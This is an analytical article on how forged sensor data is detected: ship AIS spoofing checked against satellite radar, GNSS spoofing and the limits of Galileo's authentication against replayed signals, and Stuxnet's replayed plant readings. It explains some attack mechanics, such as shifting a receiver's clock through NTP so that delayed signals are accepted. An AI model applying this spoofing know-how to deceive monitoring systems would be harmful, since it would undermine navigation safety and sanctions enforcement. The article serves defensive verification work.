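In ship tracking, the adversary can often forge every ordinary reading. International rules require large commercial ships to carry the Automatic Identification System (AIS), a transponder that broadcasts the ship's identity number, position, speed and course on two public radio channels. AIS was designed to prevent collisions, so a moving ship sends its position at least every ten seconds. Authorities and sanctions investigators now use these broadcasts to trace where ships have been. But AIS has no encryption and no way to check who sent a message or whether its contents are valid, according to *AIS Data Manipulation in the Illicit Global Oil Trade* (2023).

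A ship's transponder normally broadcasts the position given by the ship's satellite navigation receiver. Outsiders can deceive that receiver, but here the adversary is the ship's own operator, who can make the transponder send other coordinates. Some transmitters have a built-in mode for this, according to SkyTruth (2023), a group that studies shipping with satellite data. Between 18 January and 5 March 2023, the tanker Ginza broadcast more than 12,000 false positions, many in the western Black Sea. For at least part of that time, it was near the Kerch Strait, about 400 miles away.

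A filter can compare each of those positions with the ones before it and flag impossible speeds or turns. But all 12,000 come from one transmitter, so forging a consistent set is no harder than forging a single reading. The filter won't flag a false track that keeps to speeds and turns a tanker could manage, and a replay of the ship's own track from an earlier voyage would pass too. Large ships also report to their flag state every six hours through a separate satellite system, but those reports come from the ship as well, and *AIS Data Manipulation in the Illicit Global Oil Trade* describes that system's resistance to spoofing as unknown. Digital signatures would make it harder for a ship to use another ship's identity, but no harder to broadcast a false position under its own.

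Filters catch careless mistakes that a more careful operator would avoid. SkyTruth found tracks with repeated identical segments, sudden long jumps and anchored ships that never drifted. The Ukrainian news site h.ua reported in *12 танкерів «тіньового флоту» РФ у Чорному морі синхронно підробляли AIS-координати* (2026) that an investigation by Lloyd's List Intelligence and University College London had found at least 12 sanctioned tankers in the Black Sea using identical devices to send false positions. These positions all froze at 08:13 UTC, and six of the ships broadcast two positions at once. On 27 August 2026, the Pirop appeared both near the Bosphorus and about 800 km away.

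The radio signal is a better check because it travels only a little beyond the horizon. *AIS Data Manipulation in the Illicit Global Oil Trade* gives the usual range in nautical miles as 2.5(√h₁ + √h₂), where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the two antennas in metres. With antennas at 49 and 25 metres, that is 30 nautical miles. A receiver at Kerch picked up the Ginza's broadcasts, so the ship could not have been off Bulgaria. But unusual air layers can stretch the range considerably. The check also needs a receiver near the ship's true position, and the one at Kerch stopped working in late March 2023.

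### Radar, photographs and radio emissions

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) detects ships without relying on their AIS broadcasts. A satellite sends microwave pulses to the sea and records the echoes, and a computer combines echoes from a stretch of the orbit to get the detail that a much larger antenna would give. Water reflects most of the pulse away from the satellite, while a ship's steel sides and corners reflect much of it back, so the ship appears as a bright spot, even at night or through cloud. The ship's operator does not control the satellite or its data and cannot alter the echo by changing the AIS broadcast.

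Optical satellites can show more than radar, including the colour of a deck, but they need daylight and a fairly clear sky. Other satellites locate the radio signals from ships' radar and communications equipment. *Pairing AIS with RF* (Grimm, Jongman and colleagues, 2026) estimates that current commercial systems make one pass about every three hours and are accurate to about a kilometre in good conditions. Radio detection is a weaker check on a ship's reported position than satellite radar, because an operator can switch equipment off and a transmitter on a small boat could imitate a ship.

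### Matching an echo to a broadcast

To compare radar with AIS, an analyst has to decide which echo belongs to which ship. Kroodsma, Hochberg and colleagues (2022) developed a method for this in *Revealing the global longline fleet with satellite radar*, and later global work adopted it. A program first marks every spot that is much brighter than the surrounding sea and estimates its length. It then takes the last position received from each broadcasting ship before the image and the first one after it. These can be hours apart, because satellites receive AIS only intermittently.

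For each position, the program maps where such a ship is likely to be when the image is taken. Kroodsma and colleagues built 1,296 of these maps from a year of AIS data, one for each combination of six ship types, six speeds and 36 time intervals. Combining the "before" and "after" maps gives a probability density p at each echo. Paolo, Kroodsma and colleagues (2024), in *Satellite mapping reveals extensive industrial activity at sea*, multiply p by the chance that radar would detect the ship and by a factor for how well the two lengths agree. The program accepts the highest-scoring pair of ship and echo, removes both, and repeats until the scores fall below a threshold.

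The threshold depends on how crowded the water is. A match is reasonable if

p × (chance of detecting the ship) > density of echoes that match no broadcast,

since otherwise the echo more likely comes from an untracked ship or a false detection. In the part of the Indian Ocean that Kroodsma and colleagues studied, there was about one unmatched echo per 37,000 km². Suppose that a large ship was last heard from some time ago and could be anywhere within reach with equal probability. At 15 knots, its possible area grows to 37,000 km² in about four hours, after which a match is no longer safe. West of the Korean Peninsula, Paolo and colleagues found about 40 fishing vessels per 1,000 km². If hardly any of them broadcast, the same rule allows about six minutes. The real maps are more concentrated than a uniform circle, so they allow longer, but the contrast remains.

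Several errors can affect the comparison between radar and AIS. Radar displaces moving objects along the satellite's track. Paolo and colleagues note that a vehicle going faster than 100 km/h can appear more than a kilometre from its road, so a ship at 15 knots might shift by roughly 300 metres. Very bright objects produce "ghosts" a few kilometres away, and the researchers removed about 120,000 of these from 23.1 million detections. Some AIS records give the wrong ship length. An unmatched echo may also come from a ship that was broadcasting honestly but whose signal no satellite received. *DarkVesselNet* (2026) warns against calling such an echo a "dark vessel" without documenting how the matching was done. It adds that interpolating between AIS positions may be misleading for suspicious ships.

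### How much traffic public tracking misses

Paolo and colleagues applied the method to radar images from 2017 to 2021, covering more than 15 percent of the ocean and over three quarters of industrial activity at sea. They compared the echoes with 53 billion AIS positions. On average, about 63,300 vessels were present at any moment. Public tracking missed 72 to 76 percent of industrial fishing vessels and 21 to 30 percent of transport and energy vessel activity.

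These figures measure absence from public tracking, most of which need not involve deception. The international AIS requirement exempts fishing vessels, and many of the missing transport ships were in Asian waters with poor satellite reception. A learned model inferred whether each echo was a fishing vessel or another type of vessel, using the echo's length and its surroundings, such as water depth and distance from port. The researchers set the matching threshold so that the total number of matches equalled the number of broadcasting ships they expected radar to detect. This is sensible for a global count but does not establish that any particular match is right.

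### When the broadcast position is empty

Radar is most useful when it shows open water at a large ship's broadcast position. SkyTruth and the non-profit Global Fishing Watch automatically flag ships longer than 80 metres that are repeatedly missing from radar images. The Tivy Gold, a 176-metre tanker, was missing from eleven images of its broadcast positions in February and March 2023.

A single missing radar echo would not have been enough to show that the Tivy Gold's reported positions were false. In Kroodsma and colleagues' study, radar detected 42 of 46 vessels longer than 62 metres, so it missed about 9 percent of large ships. If forged positions are always empty, one miss multiplies the odds of forgery by about 11. Eleven misses would be almost impossible for a ship reporting its true position if the misses were independent. They might not be, since a hull that reflects radar poorly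 will do so every time. But radar detected the Tivy Gold normally before, between and after its false tracks, which makes that explanation implausible.

The same test is nearly useless for small vessels. Kroodsma and colleagues detected 20-metre vessels only about 20 percent of the time, so a miss multiplies the odds of forgery by only 1.25, and it would take about eleven misses to raise the odds as much as one miss of a large ship. Paolo and colleagues, using finer images, detected about 80 percent of vessels between 25 and 50 metres but missed most below 15 metres. Wooden and fibreglass hulls reflect less radar than metal ones, and a rough sea can hide a small echo.

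SkyTruth's *Analysis Shows Intercepted Oil Tanker Demonstrated Spoofing Activity* (2026) reports that a radar image from 6 July 2025 showed no ship at the position the tanker Skipper was broadcasting in the Persian Gulf. At 333 metres long, the tanker was large enough for the radar to detect. Two days later, according to TankerTrackers.com, it was at an oil terminal on Iran's Kharg Island. From 27 October to 8 December it broadcast positions off Guyana, but a satellite photograph showed it at a Venezuelan oil terminal on 18 November. The US Coast Guard boarded it on 10 December.

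### What can happen between two images

The table assumes a speed of 15 knots (about 28 km/h) and a port call of 24 hours. At that speed, a ship can be anywhere within about 330 km 12 hours after an image. If the next image shows the ship back where it started, it can have gone at most half the distance it could sail between the two images, because it had to return. A stop in port reduces that distance further.

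| Time between images | Farthest from last sighting | Farthest detour with return | Farthest port it could visit and return from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 83 km | 42 km | none |
| 12 hours | 333 km | 167 km | none |
| 24 hours | 667 km | 333 km | none |
| 6 days | 4,000 km | 2,000 km | 1,667 km |

The two Sentinel-1 radar satellites that Paolo and colleagues relied on imaged each place about every six days, and some places more often. Daily images would rule out the port visit in this example, but not a quick meeting with another ship at sea. Commercial services are moving toward daily images. Schuler (2026) reports in *Kpler Expands 'Dark Fleet' Tracking With Airbus Satellite Deal* that the data company Kpler has arranged for daily satellite imagery to help follow ships that vanish from tracking.

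Long deceptions are much easier to catch than short ones. The Skipper's false track off Guyana lasted 42 days, so even one image every six days would have given about seven chances to expose it. But satellite orbits are public, and an operator who knows when a radar satellite will pass can time a short detour to avoid it. Taking images at irregular intervals from many satellites makes this harder, even if the average interval stays the same.

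### A ship is there, but which one?

All the distances in that table assume that analysts recognise the ship each time. Radar at this resolution gives little more than a position and a rough length, which was typically off by about 22 metres in Paolo and colleagues' work. In a crowded anchorage, a false position may therefore match another ship's echo. Vessels less than a kilometre apart are also harder to detect separately, so a missing echo there is weaker evidence that a reported position is false.

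Some operators exploit this by exchanging identities. FleetLeaks' *Putin's Shadow Fleet Maneuvers Emerge in British Isles Water* (2026) describes tankers that meet fishing vessels and swap broadcast identities with them. Radar would then find a ship at both reported positions. The difference in length should reveal a tanker broadcasting a fishing boat's identity, but not a swap between two similar tankers.

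In 2020, the New Konk, a tanker linked to North Korea, took over an old identity number of a similar-looking ship, the Mouson 328. The New Konk's deck later changed from red to green in a Chinese shipyard (Hastings, Hasani and Goh, 2026, *We tracked a ship in North Korea's shadow fleet*). A radar check of its broadcast position would have found a ship of about the right size. United Nations investigators needed detailed satellite images to identify a ship with the New Konk's shape and dimensions using the false number.

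Researchers have recently tried to get more identifying information from satellite data. *SAR Vessel Detection and Gross Tonnage Estimation from Heterogeneous Datasets* (2026) estimates a ship's internal volume from radar for comparison with AIS records, which could narrow the candidates but would not separate sister ships. Grimm and colleagues tested whether a single radio detection can be matched to the right AIS track. When several ships were possible, a simple rule based on distance and time was correct about 90 percent of the time, compared with 86 percent for their more elaborate statistical model. But they simulated the radio detections by adding random errors to the AIS positions of cargo ships, so the test did not include operators trying to deceive.

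A correct finding that a ship has stopped broadcasting does not explain why it stopped. During the 2026 conflict around the Strait of Hormuz, many innocent ships switched off AIS for safety, and according to the law firm HFW, their records became indistinguishable from those of deliberate sanctions evaders.

### The price of a false echo

A small reflector is cheap, and Paolo and colleagues note that an object smaller than one pixel can still show up if it reflects strongly enough. But ordinary marine reflectors are not enough. Fishing crews attach AIS beacons with reflectors about a metre across to their lines, and Kroodsma and colleagues found no matching echo in 159 cases where such gear was drifting slowly. Radar satellites can detect the purpose-built reflectors that engineers use to calibrate them, but a single reflector would appear as one bright point, while the tanker Skipper would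 span about 17 pixels at a resolution of 20 metres. A convincing imitation would need to be about as long as the ship, move with the false track and look real in a photograph.

A real tanker would meet all those conditions. If a decoy cost $50,000 a day, 42 days would cost $2.1 million, while two million barrels of oil at $60 each are worth $120 million. These prices are illustrative, but they suggest that a false echo is affordable for a large enough cargo. Broadcasting the position of someone else's ship is cheaper still, because it requires no false echo. Radar is therefore strong evidence that a broadcast position is empty, but much weaker evidence that the right ship is there.

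## Satellite navigation: signed signals, independent clocks and motion sensing

A ship with an honest crew can also broadcast a false position if an outsider feeds its satellite navigation receiver false radio signals. In Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can't trust their navigation screens*, the navigation researcher Todd Humphreys explains that other ships then see the false position on their charts. Aircraft, phone networks and the devices that record truck drivers' hours rely on the same kind of receiver.

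### How a receiver computes its position

Each satellite broadcasts its orbit and the time at which it sends its signal. The receiver measures when the signal arrives and multiplies the travel time by the speed of light, so an error of one microsecond shifts the distance by 300 metres. The receiver's own clock is far less accurate than that, so the receiver treats its clock error as a fourth unknown beside the three coordinates of its position. For each satellite i,

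√((x − xᵢ)² + (y − yᵢ)² + (z − zᵢ)²) + c·t = ρᵢ.

Here (x, y, z) is the receiver's position, (xᵢ, yᵢ, zᵢ) the satellite's, c the speed of light, t the receiver's clock error and ρᵢ the measured distance. Engineers call ρᵢ a pseudorange because it includes the clock error. Four satellites give four equations, enough to solve for the four unknowns.

The signal arrives weaker than the background noise. To find it, the receiver slides a copy of the satellite's spreading code, a long fixed sequence of pluses and minuses, along the incoming noise until it lines up with the same code in the signal. The codes and message formats for civilian signals are public so that manufacturers can build receivers. Anyone with a suitable transmitter can therefore generate the same signals, and a transmitter a few kilometres away easily overpowers a satellite more than 20,000 km up. *Practical Spoofing Attacks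 on Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier demonstrations in which researchers used open-source software to change the position reported by phones, smartwatches and a drone.

Most receivers track more than the four satellites they need, so they can check whether the extra measurements agree with the rest. This check catches forged signals that are inconsistent with each other, but signals computed for a single false position satisfy every equation, just as the forged meter readings satisfied the power grid's equations.

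### Interference in 2026

Most statistics combine spoofing with jamming, which overwhelms satellite signals without supplying false ones. Careen's *Safe Flight Operations in a more fragmented and conflicted world*, a presentation for the airline association IATA, reports that GPS signal-loss events have risen by 60 percent since 2023. Signal loss mainly indicates jamming. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* (2026) gives two older figures. The UN's aviation agency recorded 36,253 interference events from January 2023 to September 2024, and a separate working group estimated that 41,000 flights were spoofed in a single month. These figures are not comparable because the first counts recorded events and the second estimates affected flights.

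The war that began in Iran on 28 February 2026 accounts for most of the jamming recorded at sea in early 2026. Windward, which sells ship-tracking services, reports about 978,000 jamming events worldwide in the first quarter in *GPS Jamming Is Now a Mainstream Maritime Threat*, 98 percent of them in the Middle East Gulf. One ship can presumably account for many events. Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference Complicates Navigation as Hormuz Shipping Disruption Deepens* cites an estimate of roughly 1,100 affected ships, whose reported positions put them at airports, at inland sites and over a nuclear power plant.

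Those positions are easy to reject. Schuler (2026), in *Electronic Fog of War*, describes harder cases off the United Arab Emirates, where ships appeared to sail in straight lines toward the Strait of Hormuz when they were not. Many of the affected ships may not be targets. According to the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference*, both sides probably cause the interference, and Gulf states may be spoofing signals along their own coasts to divert attack drones.

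BIMCO's *Industry Guidance on the Safe Management of Vessel Transit* (2026), written for ships passing through the strait, tells crews to prioritize what they see and what their radar shows. This advice is sound, but GPS also sets ships' clocks and steers the timing of radar equipment, as the UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory points out, so radar may share a weakness with the receiver it is supposed to check.

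### How Galileo authenticates its messages

Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, has a service called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) that lets civilian receivers check that a navigation message is genuine. No other system offers this openly, according to the European Commission's *Observer* (2025).

OSNMA gets only 40 bits every two seconds from each satellite. A common type of digital signature takes 512 bits and would fill that channel for about 26 seconds, so the designers chose message authentication codes with 40-bit tags. A forger who guesses a tag has about one chance in a trillion of being right. Anyone whose receiver held the secret key in advance could forge messages, so OSNMA publishes each key only after the satellites have sent the tags that depend on it.

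The keys form a one-way chain. The operator picks a random key K_N and computes the others from it with a hash function H:

K_(N−1) = H(K_N), K_(N−2) = H(K_(N−1)), and so on down to K_0.

Galileo then uses the keys in reverse order, starting from the K_0 end. Anyone who has K_5 can compute K_4 from it, but not K_6. A receiver that already trusts K_4 therefore hashes a newly published K_5 once and checks that the result is K_4. If it has been off for a day, it has to hash 2,880 times, which takes a small processor very little time. The root key K_0 carries an ordinary digital signature, which the receiver verifies with Galileo's public key.

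The satellites send their messages in subframes of 30 seconds, each made up of 15 two-second pages. One set of data takes three subframes to authenticate:

| Time | What the receiver gets |
|---|---|
| 0 to 30 s | The satellite's orbit and clock data |
| 30 to 60 s | Tags for those data, made with a key that is still secret |
| 60 to 90 s | The key |

The receiver checks the key against the chain, computes the tags itself and compares them with the ones it received. It has the data after 30 seconds and can verify them about 60 seconds later. Every subframe carries new data, tags for the previous data and a key for older tags, so after the first check the receiver can complete another every 30 seconds.

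The receiver stores no secrets, which is an advantage in a cheap device that its owner can open. It must still protect the public key from being swapped, so the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA)* requires integrity for the stored material but not confidentiality.

### The clock behind the signature

Once a key is public, anyone can use it to compute valid tags for false data stamped with an earlier time. A valid tag is therefore evidence only if the receiver got it before Galileo published the key. To judge that, the receiver needs a clock that the satellite signals do not set. It accepts a signal only if

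|time in the signal − time on the receiver's clock| < B,

where B is the largest error the clock may have. Wang and colleagues explain that B should be at most half the permitted window, which is 15 seconds for the usual window of 30. The European GNSS Service Centre allows windows of between 30 and 300 seconds depending on the operating mode. The wide window suits a second type of tag, whose key Galileo holds back for 330 seconds.

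An unattended device with an ordinary watch crystal would exceed the fifteen-second limit after about nine days, because the crystal is off by perhaps 20 parts per million, or 1.7 seconds a day. GPS World's *It's Galileo time* considers receivers whose clocks a workshop sets at each visit. If the visits are two years apart, the clock's average error must stay below 0.24 parts per million for the 30-second window, or 2.4 parts per million for the 300-second one. A designer has to buy a better oscillator, accept the slower tags or find a trustworthy source of time between visits.

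### From test signals to trucks

Work on OSNMA began in 2013, and the satellites started a public test phase in November 2021. Before the service started, the European Space Agency took receivers to Jammertest, a yearly event in Norway where the authorities jam and spoof navigation signals outdoors for manufacturers to test their equipment. According to ESA's *Galileo vs. spoofing* (2026), the receivers distinguished Galileo's genuine messages from maliciously altered ones. OSNMA was designed to do this, but the result provides little evidence about replayed messages, which are unaltered.

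Galileo OSNMA became operational on 24 July 2025. Since December 2025, all newly registered trucks and buses in the EU must carry a smart tachograph that supports it, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026). A tachograph records driving times and rest breaks, and also recording positions makes false records harder to produce. Romania also requires authenticated positions on new patrol vessels.

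This kind of protection is difficult in a truck because the driver, who may have a motive to falsify the record, can reach the device and its antenna. The tachograph also has a separate sensor that counts turns in the gearbox, and its readings will contradict a record that shows a moving truck as parked. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) limits the service's use in aircraft by restricting it to purposes that do not affect human safety, unless certified systems complement it.

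### A genuine signal from the wrong place

OSNMA authenticates the orbits and clock data in the message. It does not authenticate the arrival time, and the position depends on both.

Suppose someone records the signals at one place and rebroadcasts them at another, a short time D later. Every pseudorange grows by the same amount, c·D. The receiver therefore reports the recording antenna's position (x, y, z), and the whole delay appears in its estimate of the clock error t. The tags are all still valid because every rebroadcast bit originally came from Galileo.

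Wang and colleagues tested how well real equipment resists this. They used two software-defined radios, which can record and transmit almost any signal, and a commercial Septentrio receiver that supports OSNMA and takes its reference time from the internet. When the receiver had just been switched on, it accepted signals replayed 29.5 seconds late as authentic but rejected signals replayed 30.5 seconds late. They infer that this receiver applied a looser rule than the one with the bound B, since a 15-second limit would have stopped both replays.

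The researchers then set the receiver's clock back 32 seconds by interfering with its Network Time Protocol (NTP) exchange. Most devices get internet time through NTP, often without authentication. The receiver accepted signals that were 32 seconds old and displayed a difference of less than a second between its clock and the satellites' time. OSNMA depends on the adversary being unable to change the reference clock. An adversary who can change it can replay a recording of any age to a receiver that is starting up.

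A receiver already following real satellites was harder to deceive because it had a rough estimate of the time their signals should report. After an interruption, it accepted replayed signals that were up to 1.4 seconds late but flagged those that were 1.5 seconds late. An internet relay usually delays signals by only a small fraction of a second, which is within the accepted range.

The most striking result in the paper deserves more caution. A software receiver built from open-source parts accepted forged data with correct tags and placed itself at a chosen point in the Indian Ocean, but its clock check had not yet been implemented. It rejected the false data when the tags did not match and accepted them when the researchers had computed new tags from a key already published. The cryptography worked correctly in both cases, and the forgery succeeded because the clock check was missing.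 The Septentrio receiver could not track the simulated signals at all. The replay tests on it used local equipment, so they show that it accepts late signals as authentic, but the large change of position was calculated from the equations. At least one of the tests dates from April 2024, more than a year before the service officially began.

### Repairing the clock

A receiver can protect its clock fairly easily with an authenticated version of NTP, which stops an adversary from forging the server's replies. The adversary can still delay messages, but this shifts the time by at most half the round-trip time, which the receiver can measure. If the receiver ignores replies that take longer than a second, the error is at most half a second.

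That defeats old recordings but not a live relay, so the receiver also needs a finer comparison. A relay that adds a 50-millisecond delay makes the computed clock error t jump by 50 milliseconds. A quartz oscillator that is off by one part per million would take about 14 hours to drift that far, so a receiver that stores its clock error can detect the jump. OSNMA itself does not include this finer comparison. The comparison is also less reliable after a long interruption, because the clock of a receiver that has been off for a week could be out by 0.6 seconds from ordinary drift.

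European officials have not disputed this limitation. *Galileo OSNMA* (Fernandez-Hernandez, 2025), a presentation by the European Commission official in charge of Galileo's authentication, does not mention the experiments but warns that "data-authentic PVT [position, velocity and time] can also be spoofed". It lists the external clock as a requirement for a proper receiver and recommends combining OSNMA with other checks. The European GNSS Service Centre writes that the service "does not prevent spoofing" but reduces its effect. The European Commission was less careful when it told the public that receivers can reject "counterfeit or replayed signals", because they can reject a replay only if the clock exposes it.

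Some manufacturers add a replay detector. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo OSNMA enhances secure GNSS timing for critical infrastructure* describes one from Oscilloquartz, which makes timing equipment for phone and power networks. Oscilloquartz itself claims that the detector catches recordings, but without a figure for the smallest delay it can detect, a buyer cannot tell whether it would catch a fast relay.

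### When jamming breaks the authentication

Researchers at the Finnish Geospatial Research Institute recorded real jamming in eastern Estonia and found that authentication failed for individual satellites even though nobody was spoofing their signals. The jamming was moderate and the receiver never completely lost track of the satellites, according to the abstract in RNTF's *Galileo ONSMA impacted by jamming* (2026).

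The message format makes this plausible. A complete authentication takes three subframes, or 45 pages. If noise corrupts 1 percent of pages at random, all 45 arrive intact 64 percent of the time. If it corrupts 5 percent, they all arrive intact only 10 percent of the time. Real receivers can do somewhat better because satellites also send tags for neighbouring satellites' data.

Where jamming is common, a failed authentication is weak evidence of spoofing, because jamming also makes authentication fail. A system that rejects every unauthenticated position will often have no position near a war zone, so it needs a fallback. That fallback can't be unauthenticated satellite signals, because a forger could then disable the protection with a jammer.

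### Authenticating the ranging signal

Galileo's next step protects the spreading code, from which the receiver measures distance. The Signal Authentication Service (SAS) encrypts the code on a separate Galileo frequency, so that a forger cannot generate it in advance. Fernandez-Hernandez (2026), in *Beyond OSNMA*, explains how a receiver can check a code that it does not know:

1. Before a journey, it downloads short pieces of the future code, encrypted with OSNMA keys that Galileo has not yet published.
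2. During the journey, it records a few tens of milliseconds of the raw signal.
3. When OSNMA publishes the key, it decrypts the matching piece of code and looks for it in the recording.

If the recording contains the code, the code's position in it gives an authenticated distance. *Testing Galileo SAS with Encrypted Signal in Space* points out that this design avoids storing any long-term secret in the receiver. However, the user needs an internet connection beforehand and a receiver that supports the extra frequency.

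On 16 September 2026, five satellites transmitted the encrypted signal for two hours, and receivers at Jammertest and in the Netherlands computed their positions from it. ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions* (2026) says validation will follow in 2027. The Commission had aimed to start the service in early 2027.

SAS makes it much harder to shift one satellite's signal relative to another's, because the forger receives all the signals mixed together below the noise and cannot use the still-secret code to separate them. The forger can still record and rebroadcast the whole mixture without decrypting it. The prototype receiver therefore checks for a second, weaker copy of each signal and for unexplained changes in signal strength. The Commission's slides describe the measured distance as authentic only "under some assumptions". The clock remains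 essential because anyone can generate the code once the key is published.

### Measuring motion without radio

Inertial sensors provide an independent check on satellite navigation because they receive no signal from outside. Accelerometers measure changes in speed, gyroscopes measure rotation, and a computer adds up these measurements from a known starting point to estimate position. If a ship's reported position jumps 40 km to an airport in a few seconds, even a phone's accelerometer could rule out the enormous acceleration this would require.

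Small errors add up too. If an accelerometer has a constant bias b, the speed error after time t is b·t and the position error is

½ b t².

An accelerometer bias of 0.001 m/s², about a ten-thousandth of gravity, gives a calculated position error of 1.8 metres after one minute, 180 metres after ten and 6.5 km after an hour. The calculation is for straight-line motion with a constant bias, an exactly known starting point and perfect gyroscopes.

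Two of these simplifications matter in practice. In a full inertial navigator, the drifting position also tilts the computer's estimate of which way is down, and the resulting misreading of gravity pushes the position estimate back. With perfect gyroscopes, the error would swing between zero and about 1.3 km every 84 minutes, reaching about 0.8 km after an hour. Imperfect gyroscopes increase the error. One that is off by a degree an hour has tilted by a sixth of a degree after ten minutes, and part of gravity then registers as a sideways acceleration of nearly 0.03 m/s². By then, that alone has put the position off by about 1.7 km, compared with 180 metres from the accelerometer.

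The accelerometer's drift determines how large a slow shift in position a forger can hide. A shift of 100 metres over ten minutes stays within the uncertainty of the accelerometer in the example, but a shift of 5 km in that time does not. A less obvious danger is that most navigation systems continuously use satellite positions to estimate and correct the accelerometer's bias. If a forger adds a false acceleration of 0.001 m/s² to the position, the estimator may attribute it to accelerometer bias and adjust the inertial reading to agree with the forgery. To provide an independent check, at least one inertial track has to run without satellite corrections, or take them only from positions confirmed by other means.

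### Where the signals come from

Real satellites are spread across the sky, but a single spoofing transmitter sends all its false signals from one direction. A receiver can detect this with two antennas. At Galileo's main civilian frequency, the wavelength is 19 cm. If the antennas are half a wavelength apart, a signal arriving from 30 degrees to the left travels a quarter of a wavelength farther to the right antenna, and a signal from 30 degrees to the right travels a quarter of a wavelength farther to the left one. Signals from one transmitter all have the same path difference, whichever satellites they imitate. The receiver can detect this without knowing which way it is facing.

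More antennas measure a signal's direction more accurately, and an array can also reduce its sensitivity toward a jammer. Reflections from buildings make the comparison less accurate. A forger could spread several transmitters around the target, though this is hard to do around a moving aircraft. Someone who owns the vehicle could easily connect to the cables behind the antennas instead. The check can therefore be relied on against a distant stranger with one transmitter, but if the adversary is the truck's driver, it is no more trustworthy than an ordinary sensor reading.

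### Ground stations and magnetic maps

Aircraft can still navigate by radio beacons on the ground. With distance-measuring equipment (DME), the aircraft sends a pair of pulses, a station replies after a fixed delay, and the round-trip time gives the distance to within a few hundred metres. Other beacons give a bearing (VOR) or guide a landing (ILS). Careen urges governments to keep all three until robust alternatives exist. None of these signals carries cryptographic proof, so a determined forger could imitate them too. But they are much stronger than satellite signals and use other frequencies, so a transmitter that counterfeits GPS over a large area of sea does not affect them. Their main drawback is coverage, because there are no stations in mid-ocean and each one costs money to maintain.

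Magnetic navigation compares the magnetic field measured along the route with a map. Rocks in the Earth's crust change the field by tens or hundreds of nanotesla, out of a total of about 50,000, in a pattern that differs from place to place. This pattern is very difficult to forge from a distance because a magnet's field falls with the cube of the distance. Adding 100 nanotesla from a kilometre away would take something like a coil 200 metres across carrying 16,000 amperes. Forgery is trivial from inside the vehicle, where a neodymium magnet of one cubic centimetre adds about 200 nanotesla at a distance of one metre. The vehicle's own engines and wiring cause disturbances of similar size, and much of the engineering work goes into removing them.

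The table compares these checks. Precision and cost are rough orders of magnitude.

| Check | Precision | Where it works | Cost | Who could still defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-running inertial sensor | Metres after a minute, hundreds of metres or more after ten | Everywhere, but only for a limited time | A few dollars in a phone, tens of thousands or more in an airliner | Someone with access to the device or its starting position |
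| Antenna array | A few degrees of direction | Wherever the receiver has satellite signals | Hundreds to tens of thousands of dollars | Someone with several transmitters or access to the cables |
| Ground radio | A few hundred metres for DME | Within range of the stations | Low for aircraft that already carry it, high for whoever runs the stations | Someone with a second, suitable transmitter |
| Magnetic map | Tens of metres to kilometres | Over well-surveyed ground with a distinctive field | High, mostly trial systems | Someone aboard with a magnet, or someone who can alter the map |

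OSNMA costs much less than any of these because, according to ESA, many receivers need only new software. It is probably the best protection for the money for a phone or a delivery van. An airliner already has inertial sensors and ground radio, so its protection depends largely on whether its computer compares the satellite position with them or lets the satellite position override them.

Companies that sell inertial and magnetic navigation often describe it as unjammable or immune to spoofing. This is fair in the sense that the sensors don't rely on radio signals, but it doesn't establish how precise they are. Some vendors give precision only as a multiple of what an unaided inertial unit would achieve, which depends heavily on the quality of that unit and the length of the flight. These systems also need a starting position, and if it comes from GPS, an aircraft that takes off from an airport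 where GPS is being spoofed will carry the error until something else corrects it.

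## Industrial plants: replayed readings, probe signals and mechanical trips

In a large plant, small, rugged computers called industrial controllers read the sensors and operate the valves and motors. The screens in the control room usually show the readings that the controllers send. An adversary who takes over a controller can therefore damage the equipment and forge the readings that would reveal the damage. The best-documented case is Stuxnet, malicious software that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz.

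### What the operators at Natanz saw

Natanz enriches uranium in gas centrifuges, whose rotors spin uranium hexafluoride gas at close to vacuum. When the Stuxnet malware attacked the plant, the centrifuges ran in groups of 164, called cascades. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes two attacks in Stuxnet's code. An early version raised the gas pressure, and a later one changed the rotors' speed. The two versions deceived the operators in different ways.

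The pressure attack took over the controllers of the system that protects a cascade when centrifuges break. It kept gas from leaving while more flowed in. *Stuxnet 0.5*, an analysis by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues at the security company Symantec, found that the malware first stored 21 snapshots of the controller's inputs and outputs, one second apart, and then replayed them in a loop. The plant's own control program kept running, but it received the recorded pressures, and its commands no longer reached the valves. The control room's screens and software alarms received the same recording.

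A better alarm program would not have helped if it took its data from the same controller, because the recorded readings were consistent with each other. Extra pressure sensors would not have helped either, because the malware could have replayed their readings too. A program might have detected that the random noise repeated every 21 seconds, but a forger can avoid that with a longer recording.

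The exhaust valves, which release excess gas, had their own pressure controllers, which should have opened the valves whatever the main controller did. But the main controller had a data link to them and could change how they converted a sensor's signal into a pressure, so they were not independent of it. Langner infers, with some uncertainty, that Stuxnet used this link to make the pressure controllers treat every signal as normal pressure.

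Stuxnet's speed attack suspended the control program rather than replaying recorded readings. The rotors normally turned at 63,000 revolutions per minute. About once a month, Stuxnet either drove them at up to 84,600 for 15 minutes or slowed them to 120 and brought them back up, which took 50 minutes. While suspended, the control program stopped copying the measured speeds into the controller's memory. Monitoring software reads that memory rather than the motor drives, so it would have shown the last normal speed. Because the speed is constant in normal operation, a frozen number would have looked normal.

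Nobody has established how much damage the attacks did. McDonald and colleagues could not tell whether the pressure attack succeeded. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, from the Institute for Science and International Security, reports a major problem in at least 11 cascades between November 2009 and late January 2010, but Langner warns that the trouble at Natanz in that period could have had another cause.

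### Triton and the safety controller

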